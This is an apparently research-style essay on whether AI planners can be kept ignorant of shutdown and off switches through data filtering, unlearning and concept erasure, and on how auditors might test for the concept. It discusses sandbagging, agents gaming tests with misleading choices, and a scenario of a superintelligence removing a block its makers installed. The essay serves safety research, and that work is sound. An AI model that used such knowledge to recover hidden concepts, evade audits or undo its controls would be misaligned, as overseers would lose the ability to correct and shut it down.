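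The invented city names gave the models a label to attach their knowledge to, but an omitted off switch would have no label. One test came closer to that situation by using examples from a hidden pair of arithmetic rules, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", without naming either rule or the pair. The models did poorly at picking the right pair from a list, though better than the researchers' baseline.

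In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But in their tests GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and current models are far more capable than either.

The experiment also leaves open whether a model can build a concept that was missing from all of its training text. Better scores on the same tasks would not settle this, because the models already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A filtered model that knows about switches could do the same with "the red handle on panel 4".

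### A model from before computers

The language model talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, provides a harder test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it from scratch on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. This text should predate the digital computer. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 does not reliably remove later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), though it would take much less compute.

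Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise is measured in bits per byte of text and is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found similar rises in several historical models and none in a modern one. They add that surprise cannot rule out leaks. Average surprise can rise even if the model knows a few later events well.

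Some later text had leaked into the training data. An earlier, smaller version of talkie knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the 13-billion-parameter model knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute the leak to wrong dates in catalogues and later additions to old books. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition.

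Other historical models have the same problem:

- Luo and colleagues trained a model on text up to 1913 that knew about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a flaw in their date filter, which dated some long-running series by their first year.
- They also mention a model of London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Scanning the old books had added a trace of computers to them.
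- The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* warns that the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some data from after 1900.

Modern models also influenced talkie directly. During post-training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 held practice conversations with it. Levine and colleagues concede that such grading inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this stage, the smaller version answered in listicles. A designer who filters shutdown out of the training text but uses an ordinary model as the grader could reintroduce attitudes to shutdown in the same way.

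The leaks in talkie seem small, but a model's failure to answer is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Luo and colleagues asked talkie's conversational version about 1,025 events from after 1930. It gave correct information about 0.9% of them (roughly nine) and never also gave the right year. For 719 earlier events, it gave correct information about 53.3% and also the right year for 34.5%. Before post-training, the same model gave correct information about only 8.8% of those earlier events and also the right year for only 2.9%.

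Levine and colleagues gave talkie and similar models a set of short Python exercises to see whether a model with no knowledge of computers could learn to program one. Each prompt included some example programs, and each model had 100 attempts per exercise. These models solved far fewer exercises than models trained on web text, though the share they solved rose slowly with the amount of training. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

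In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (2026), the writer Robin Sloan reports asking talkie a more conceptual question, whether there might be any correspondence between electric circuits and the logic of George Boole. Talkie answered "I think not". Claude Shannon showed in the late 1930s that circuits can carry out Boole's logic, an insight behind all digital computers. Sloan doesn't consider the question a fair test, because talkie has not been trained to reason at length.

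Missing concepts explain only part of talkie's weakness. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on web text. The twin does better on standard tests, though the two models perform similarly on basic language and number tasks. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the twin's lead, and poor transcription may account for some of the rest. In controlled experiments, models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. A web-trained model on talkie's Hugging Face page appears to be the twin, so others can repeat the comparison.

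talkie's failures are some evidence that a model of this size does not work out modern computing from older text, and the leaks make that evidence slightly stronger, since even a little help from later decades was not enough. If a larger model succeeds, the leaks will make the result harder to interpret, because it may have read about computers in somebody's 1960 preface. The Python exercises also measure how well a model learns from examples, which is different from inventing the idea of a computer unprompted.

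The idea of an off switch is much easier to recover than that of a computer, because the newspapers and patents of the 1920s already often mentioned switches, fuses and power stations.

### Reading about it on the job

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of return "ununlearning". Unlearning removes knowledge from a trained model, and the prompt then supplies it again. This also works with knowledge the model never had, so even perfect filtering of the training data cannot prevent it.

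In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If the developer removes the concept of a tiger, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so a user can restore the tiger by describing a big, striped cat. A user could describe an off switch in the same way, using ideas about current and wiring that a data-centre planner needs for other work.

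Shumailov and colleagues did not test their argument with an experiment, but the results from *Deep Ignorance* support it, because its filtered models could use biological information that the researchers supplied in the prompt.

A language-model agent's prompt includes both the user's instructions and whatever the agent's tools return, such as files, emails, error messages and system logs. A scheduling agent might run a routine command and learn that its server restarted an hour ago. It might open a shared calendar and read "scheduler down for maintenance at six". A clock that shows 14:02 at one step and 15:10 at the next can also reveal an interruption.

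Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter what the model receives in use. This is harder than filtering training data in one respect, because a single clear sentence in the prompt can be enough to reintroduce a concept. If an agent receives 1,000 messages about shutdown in a year, a filter that catches 99% of them still lets ten through. Shumailov and colleagues expect such filters to be imperfect because the meaning of a message depends on its context. They also consider teaching a model that a subject is off limits, but point out that its refusals can reveal information. Similarly, a planner that saw a blanked-out calendar entry for six and was then interrupted at six could infer that the entry was about the interruption.

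Information in an agent's prompt is at least temporary. Designers can start each task with an empty prompt, stop the agent from keeping notes and avoid training it on its own records, though the agent will then repeat mistakes it could have learned from. A classical planner with a closed vocabulary is better protected because its model cannot represent the calendar entry.

### Noticing the gap

A very capable system might recover an omitted concept without being told about it. The online essay *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that such a system would discover an exclusion and remove it. The essay discusses Yudkowsky's proposal to stop an early superintelligence from thinking about distant superintelligences, which might otherwise manipulate it.

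In the essay's scenario, the system reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt an opponent whose slow replies suggest that he is not on Earth. The system starts to wonder whether its makers are who they seem to be. Whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences, it runs into a strange mental block. Its makers probably installed the block with good intentions, but an alien superintelligence posing as them could have done the same, so the system removes it to be safe.

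The essay describes this as a single scenario, open to obvious objections. The scenario requires a system that can inspect and rewrite its own thinking, and a block that the system can detect. Omitting text from the training data may leave nothing to detect. For example, The Decoder reports that when talkie was asked about 2026, it described steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days.

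A planner that keeps learning from its errors can pick up a stand-in for an omitted concept without noticing that the concept is missing. For example, it can learn that technicians' visits and failed jobs tend to occur together.

### Pressure from the task

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem about what an agent must know to cope with change. In their setting, the environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of them, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well things went. Someone then intervenes on the variables, for example by fixing one at a single value, flipping one from true to false, or choosing at random among such changes. The agent knows what changed but has no chance to practise. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible decisions minus the expected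 utility of its own.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret after every change of this kind, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the true causal model of everything that affects its utility, including how variables it never observes affect one another. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can keep its regret low.

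The theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent's decision affects its utility only directly, and does not change any other variable that affects it.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The set of variables includes every common cause of two or more of the others.
- The probabilities and utilities do not cancel out by exact coincidence. (This is why the theorem holds for "almost all" environments.)

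The server from the earlier examples is on 90% of the time and completes 95% of its jobs when it is on. Each night an agent either runs a job on this server or sends it to a contractor. A completed job is worth 1. The contractor always delivers but charges 0.2, which leaves 0.8. Running the job on the server is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 on average, so the agent should run it there. If the agent learns that the server will be on only 80% of the time, that value falls to 0.76 and the agent should use the contractor.

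The best choice changes when the server is on about 84% of the time (0.8/0.95). An agent that switches at exactly that point must contain the 95% completion rate in some form, whether or not it has a variable by that name. If the agent is allowed a regret of 0.02, it may switch anywhere between 82% and 86%, which is consistent with a completion rate between 93% and 97%. An agent that makes consistently good decisions about an unreliable server must therefore have some information about how the server affects its jobs.

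However, the theorem does not determine whether the agent will learn the omitted concept or make worse decisions. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. If the data contain no information about the server's state, the agent will make worse decisions when the server's reliability changes. Suppose it always assumes a success rate of 85.5%, and the server is then on only half the time. It will keep running jobs on the server for an average of 0.475 each when it could get 0.8 from the contractor, a regret of 0.325 per job. The concept returns if engineers notice these losses and add the missing data.

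A designer can avoid the problem by describing the environment without the server if it runs only one job a night, because the server's failures are already counted in the job's 85.5% chance of success. But if the server runs two jobs a night, it is a common cause of both results. Two unrelated jobs with this success rate would both fail on about 2% of nights, while two jobs on a shared server both fail on about 10%, because one outage stops them both. An agent that has to avoid losing both jobs needs the higher figure, and it can learn that figure from the records without any variable for the server.

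The first condition excludes the most worrying case, in which a planner bolts the server-room door, because bolting the door affects whether the server stays on. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the condition mainly simplifies their proofs. *General agents contain world models* already covers agents whose actions change their environment. It also proves that an agent can act optimally for the next step alone without learning how its actions change the world. Such an agent would avoid the pressure to model those changes, but it would hardly be a planner.

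Engineers can also reduce the agent's incentive to learn about the server by changing what the task rewards. If they score only the jobs that ran while the server was on, the completion rate is 95% whether the door is bolted or open, and knowing about the server no longer improves the score. The agent will then value its own server at 0.95 every night, even during a week of power cuts, so someone else has to decide when to use the contractor.

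## Testing for a concept through behaviour

An agent that keeps running jobs on its own server through a week of power cuts behaves as if it had no concept of an outage. It may lack the concept, have it but fail to apply it here, or be hiding what it knows. To find out whether the concept is present, testers use elicitation, which means prompting or training a model to show the most it knows or can do.

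### Why a wrong answer is ambiguous

Language models often fail to produce facts that they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts. They then asked four ordinary questions about the same fact, two of them in reverse. A model may have stored the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet be unable to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

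GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts, but frontier models could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. A tester who asked one question and allowed no reasoning would have recorded many of these facts as missing.

Small changes to the prompt can also recover answers that a model otherwise gets wrong. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), supplying the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of errors on longer answers, while random or wrong first tokens did not help. The right token gives away part of the answer, so some of these corrections may be lucky guesses. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards. In 77.3% of cases the fault was the format or wordiness of the answer,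 and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the answers. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that five examples or a simple rewording could raise accuracy more than tenfold on material that unlearning had supposedly removed.

A test for the concept of an off switch needs several formats, because a scheduling agent that gives a useless answer to "What would happen if someone unplugged your server?" might still correctly complete an incident report that begins with a technician pulling a plug.

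Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to rule out. Neuropsychologists use forced-choice questions to detect it in people. Someone who knows nothing should get about half of 100 two-choice questions right, and 40 or fewer less than 3% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small language models told to underperform favoured answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the right ones. If the right answers are spread evenly across positions, the score stays near chance and looks like ignorance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of models built to underperform, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging.

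### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and never sees a sign of the concept. If the model shows the concept with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no sign at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the planner uses the concept at a rate below about 3/300, or 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At that rate, a planner that makes 1,000 decisions a day could still use the concept about ten times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

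The trials must also be independent. If the tester writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times, the results may count as little more than 30 trials, which give a bound of about 10%. If the person or program grading the answers misses a fifth of the signs, the bound from 300 trials rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Most importantly, the bound covers only the kind of question sampled, so three hundred questions about power cuts give no bound on how often the agent will lock the server-room door.

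Multiple-choice tests give weaker bounds because guessing hides small amounts of knowledge. A model that scores exactly 25% on 300 four-choice questions could have a true score of up to about 30%. It would reach 30% if it knew 6% or 7% of the answers and guessed the rest.

### Training hidden knowledge back

A relearning test trains a model on a few related facts and checks whether others come back. The idea is older than language models. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work from 1987 and 1989 in which neural networks relearned forgotten material with less training than they first needed. In that work, training on unrelated associations could even restore the forgotten material.

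Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this into a test of whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They took facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five parts of 157 facts each. After unlearning all five parts, they trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The four parts don't contain the answers to the fifth, so any large recovery in accuracy on the fifth must come from information still in the model.

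For facts learned in the original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. To check that the retraining didn't simply teach the missing facts, Deeb and Roger gave it to a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays reached only 31.2%, compared with about 25% for guessing. In a harder test, they built a model that hid some birthdays while still answering questions about others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%.

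If retraining a model on some facts fails to recover the others, that doesn't prove the others were removed. Each fact might still be hidden in a different place, so that retraining on some doesn't expose the rest. The test also requires facts that a model cannot infer from one another, which makes it unsuitable for skills such as programming.

The test is unsuitable for the general idea of shutdown for the same reason. A model that learns from the training set that pulling a plug stops a server can infer that a tripped breaker does too. The test works better for details of an installation that a designer might filter out instead, such as the location of the emergency stop. The designer could train the model on some of these details and see whether it can supply the rest.

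Later tests found that even less training can be enough to restore unlearned knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) cites a model that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU, a method that disrupts a network's internal activity on harmful prompts. After unlearning, the model answered 29.9% of questions about hazardous biology correctly. After training on five samples of the material it was supposed to keep, it scored 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning raised the accuracy of an RMU model by 27 percentage points and that of a model treated with an adaptive version of RMU by 30. Some of the 11 unlearned models in that study recovered little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour.

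Some newer methods appear to resist retraining better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that its method resisted retraining on 200 unrelated questions and answers, while a rival method designed to resist relearning rose to 58% on the paper's measure of recovered knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to versions of a model with the same degree of unlearning, because recoveries are hard to compare when models start from different scores. Its method consistently reduced recovery in that comparison. Both results depend on which retraining the researchers tried.

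The choice of retraining text can change the outcome. *BLUR* (2025) found that relearning works better the more the new text overlaps with the removed material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) instead found that sentence form mattered. Text in the same form restored forgotten answers even when it was about other people or things, while text about the same people or things in a different form did not. A tester should therefore vary both subject and form before concluding that retraining does not restore the removed material.

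Slow relearning can mislead as well. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned it on text that omitted some of the rules. The network took longer to relearn the lowest-level rules than an untrained network took to learn them, because retraining first had to undo the suppression caused by fine-tuning.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

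A reference model, trained in the same way but without the material in question, shows how fast a model without the knowledge would learn it. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a capable model to behave like one that had never encountered a skill. The two then behaved alike, but the originally capable model recovered the skill faster than the other learned it.

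When retrained on a few examples, an unlearned model can recover a concept more or less fully than a model that never learned it. *UNO* (2025) used 20 examples to retrain image generators that had unlearned a class of images. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models recovered less than a reference model trained without that class, but on photographs of faces, every unlearned model recovered more.

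*Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) uses a reference model to check the test itself. It considers a company that fine-tunes a language model on some records and later has to delete a few of them. A common test measures whether the deleted records are still more familiar to the model than records it was never trained on. The result is the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random deleted record above a random comparison record. An AUC of 0.5 means the test cannot tell the two groups apart, and a value near 0 or 1 means it can.

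They used two language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two collections of text, ArxivMIA and BookMIA. In each run they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records, 200 of which they would later delete. They made the reference model by fine-tuning the same base model on only the other 800. Since the reference model never trained on the 200 records, a valid check should give it an AUC near 0.5, and they accepted anything from 0.45 to 0.55.

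The reference models, which had never been fine-tuned on the deleted records, scored 0.474 and 0.473 on ArxivMIA. On BookMIA they scored 0.122 and 0.257, so the check would have falsely detected traces of those records, probably because the comparison records came from a different population of books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison records with unused ones from the same source as the deleted records, the score of 0.257 rose to 0.523.

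They then tested three cheaper unlearning methods on ArxivMIA with one of the models. To pass, a method had to meet three conditions in the same run:

- The AUC had to fall between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The model's error on the deleted records had to move at least half as far as retraining had moved it, with little change on the records it should keep.
- Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, could rise by no more than 10%.

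No setting of any method passed. Four settings of one method had an average AUC near 0.5, but perplexity on the retained records was at least 12 times higher. Someone checking only the AUC would have mistaken this damage for successful forgetting. A routine update on 200 new records also moved the error on the "deleted" records 13% of the way towards the reference, although it deleted nothing.

Gulati and Wunder describe their audit as "an empirical assurance procedure, not a formal unlearning guarantee". A pass would mean that one detector could not find the records, and a stronger detector still might. They are equally careful about zero counts. When a detector raises no false alarms in *n* records, they enter a rate of 1/*n* and note that this is not a confidence bound. (If the true rate were 1/*n*, the chance of seeing no false alarms would still be about 37%.)

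For an omitted off switch, the reference would be a model trained from scratch without text about shutdown. The filtering experiments described earlier produced such models for other subjects, but only at modest sizes, and retraining a frontier model from scratch would cost far too much for a routine audit. Even if the audited model matched the reference, that would show only that it behaves as if it had not read the removed text. The reference itself may have learned the idea of shutdown from the remaining text.

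### Recovering a world model from choices

An agent's choices can reveal its predictions even if it cannot answer questions about them. In the procedure from *General agents contain world models*, a tester offers an agent two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Both goals require the agent to return to the same state and take the same action *n* times. One is met if a chosen outcome happens at most *r* times, and the other if it happens more than *r* times. The tester raises *r* from 0 and notes the value at which the agent switches goals. The agent is acting as if the outcome will occur about that many times in *n* attempts.

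In the server example, 5% of jobs fail with the door bolted and 14.5% with it open, because people can then reach the switch. Suppose the tester offers the agent two goals for a series of 20 jobs, "at most *r* fail" and "more than *r* fail", and the agent's first action shows its choice. If each job has an independent chance of failing, the first goal has these chances of success:

| *r* | Door bolted | Door open |
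|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 4% |
| 1 | 74% | 19% |
| 2 | 92% | 43% |
| 3 | 98% | 67% |

A competent agent picks "at most *r* fail" whenever that is more than 50% likely. If it has learned both failure rates, it starts picking this option at *r* = 1 when the door is bolted and at *r* = 3 when it is open. If the omission has worked as intended, the agent predicts a 5% failure rate in both cases and starts at *r* = 1 both times. Because the tester never has to mention the switch, the test can also detect a stand-in for it. To check that the difference comes from access to the switch and not from something else about the door, the tester can repeat the test with a server whose switch nobody can reach from that room.

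The theorem guarantees less than the example suggests. For a perfect agent with the door open, its error bound at *n* = 20 is about 11 percentage points, which is wider than the gap between the two failure rates. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a tighter bound by testing one transition at a time, with goals of "exactly *r*" and "exactly *r* + 1" occurrences. This bound is 2.4 points for the same agent. If the agent may fall 10% short of the best possible chance of success, the bound is about 4.5 points, which is still small enough to tell the two rates apart.

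Lu and colleagues also prove that an imperfect agent of a simple kind must do badly at some sufficiently long goal, so a tester cannot assume that an agent is competent at every goal. The test may still work in practice. *General agents contain world models* reports an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions in which the world model was recovered accurately on average, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

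The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A permanent "off" state makes this impossible, so a test for shutdown has to use outages that end. The theorem also assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world, which is how it recovers the true probabilities. But if the omission works, the planner is wrong about open doors by design. The paper allows for this by assuming instead that the agent plans well according to its own model, which the procedure then recovers. Lu and colleagues' algorithm takes the true probability as an input and issues a certificate only if the agent's choices are consistent with that probability. For jobs with the door open, the designer would want the agent to fail this test, but it could also fail because it plans badly. Neither method rules out an agent that recognises the test and chooses misleading goals.

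### Testing what a model learns easily

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, look at how a model generalises from a few examples. Their inductive bias probe starts with a guess about which states the model might use to organise its inputs. The tester gives each state a random label, fine-tunes a copy of the model on a small set of labelled inputs, and checks its answers on new inputs. After many repetitions with different labels, the tester calculates two scores:

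- R-IB is how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer.
- D-IB is how often two inputs in different states get different answers.

A model can predict very well and still do badly on this kind of test. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted later positions almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which was different for each of five sets of solar systems. Networks trained on the board game Othello nearly always chose legal moves, but on new tasks they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

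To adapt the probe to an off switch, a tester could collect logs of interrupted jobs, half from servers that someone switched off and half from servers that stalled for other reasons. The gaps in the two sets should be similar in length, and none of the logs should name the cause. The labels would be two actions, "run the next job here" and "send it to the contractor". In some repetitions, the right action would be to run the job here after a switch-off and send it to the contractor after a stall. In the others, the two actions would be swapped.

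If the fine-tuned copies choose correctly for 90% of new logs of each kind, with independent errors, R-IB and D-IB are both 0.82. If their choices are unrelated to the cause of the interruption, the scores add up to 1, because the choices for two logs agree equally often whether or not the logs share a cause. The tester should run the same procedure on an untrained network, since a network learns something about the distinction from fine-tuning itself. On Othello, an untrained transformer had a D-IB of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the trained one.

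A high score would show that the agent can easily learn to base its choices on the off switch, but not that it already does. A low score would not rule out shortcuts that work only in particular tasks, like the planetary model's separate laws of gravity. A scheduler might have no general category for "switched off" and still have learned that jobs go better when the door is bolted. The choice between goals for 20 jobs could reveal that shortcut, because it directly measures the agent's predictions for the door.

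## Looking for a concept inside the network

A choice between goals reveals an agent's predictions only for situations the tester thinks to set up. Someone with access to the network can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes from an input and passes to the next. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in those activations.

For the scheduling agent, an auditor could record the activations at 10,000 moments, half with the server on and half with it off, and train a probe on most of them. If the probe then identifies the server's state 95% of the time on the rest, the activations carry information about that state. But the probe may be computing the state from separate pieces of information that the network itself never combined. If the probe is right only 50% of the time, the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to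 read it.

### Control tasks

The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. More powerful probes are small neural networks. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

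"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" proposed control tasks to measure how well probes can memorise labels. In its main experiment, probes read the activations of a language model called ELMo and labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "the" might always count as a verb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

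| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe did almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, explains that low selectivity leaves the question open, because nobody can tell what such a probe relied on.

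A good control preserves the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well by using only a state's position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another. If operators usually switch the server off at night, an auditor could shuffle the labels within each hour of the day to check that the probe detects more than the time.

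Control tasks protect against false claims that a concept is present. For an auditor who wants to establish absence, the greater risk is that a probe misses a concept that is there, and weakening the probe to make it more selective increases that risk.

### Information, and who can use it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to restricting probes at all. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activations *R* reduces uncertainty about the concept *T*:

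*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*<sub>*q*</sub>(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T* before anyone looks at the activations, and *H*<sub>*q*</sub>(*T* | *R*) is the average error of the probe *q*, measured in bits. Every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, however complex that probe is. On this view, if a probe learns the task from the activations, then the activations contain the information.

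Pimentel and colleagues also argue that a network's activations cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence they are computed from. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much. By the same reasoning, the activations of a network that reads the server's logs contain all the information about outages that is in the logs, even if nobody has trained the network. Whether a concept is absent in this sense therefore depends only on the input. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need to define how easy information is to extract.

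*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers such a definition, called V-information. Its example is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. The message has high mutual information with the plans, but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. V-information therefore begins with a family *V* of predictors that the reader can compute. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the formula:

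*I*<sub>*V*</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(*Y* | *X*)

The first term on the right is the lowest average error a predictor in *V* can achieve without seeing *X*, and the second is the lowest with *X*. Decrypting a message increases its usable information, although no processing can increase its mutual information with the plans. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

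*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how long a message must be to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe makes the message longer, so researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity.

### Two switches and one power supply

A staircase light often has a switch at each end and is on when both are in the same position. Suppose a server gets its power through two switches wired in this way, and a network has one activation for each switch, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. Each is +1 for up or −1 for down, at random. The state of the power, *z*, is their product:

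| *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | *z* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 (on) |
| −1 | −1 | +1 (on) |
| +1 | −1 | −1 (off) |
| −1 | +1 | −1 (off) |

The average activations are (0, 0) when the power is on, because the first two rows cancel out, and they are also (0, 0) when it is off. A linear probe that predicts *z* as *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> has an average squared error of 1 + *b*<sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>. This error is lowest when *b* and both weights are zero, so the best linear probe always predicts 0, whatever the activations are. A probe that multiplies the two activations predicts *z* correctly every time.

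The activations therefore contain one bit of information about the power, but a linear predictor can use none of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information but low usable information.

Because the averages are equal, linear probes are "at chance" by the measures that training normally minimises, such as squared error. A linear rule can still get more than half of the answers right. For example, the hand-chosen rule "on only if *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> is above 1" gets three of the four rows right.

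### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) presents least-squares concept erasure, a method that edits activations so that linear predictors can't detect a concept. It relies on a theorem that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess on any convex loss if and only if the average activations are the same whether or not the concept applies. Convex losses are a class of error measures that includes squared error and the usual loss for training classifiers.

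The method first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the part that correlates with the concept and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes at most one direction. Among all linear edits with the same guarantee, it makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

In the two-switch example, the averages already match, so LEACE changes nothing. Its guarantee holds, but multiplying the two activations still reveals whether the power is on. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can prevent every nonlinear reader from recovering a concept without causing other damage, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

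He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe further limits. The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. On those data, a fully trained linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so an auditor learns nothing from that result. A linear score can also rank cases well even when its averages are equal. Suppose a score is always 0 when the power is off. When the power is on, it is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but treating the lower score as "on" correctly ranks 75% of random pairs of one "on" case and one "off" case.

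An erased concept can also remain detectable within subgroups. He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube. The two are closely linked, since 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure appeared to work only across all patients together, where an attacker with only the edited activations was worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

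They prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the task and the concept are linked. No edit can remove all linear information about the concept, both overall and within each task outcome, and still leave a linear signal for the task. Job completion and server power are linked, and the theorem applies to them if every combination of the two occurs, as when backup batteries let a few jobs finish after the power goes off. Activations that linearly predict job completion must then contain linear information about the power, either overall or among jobs with the same result.

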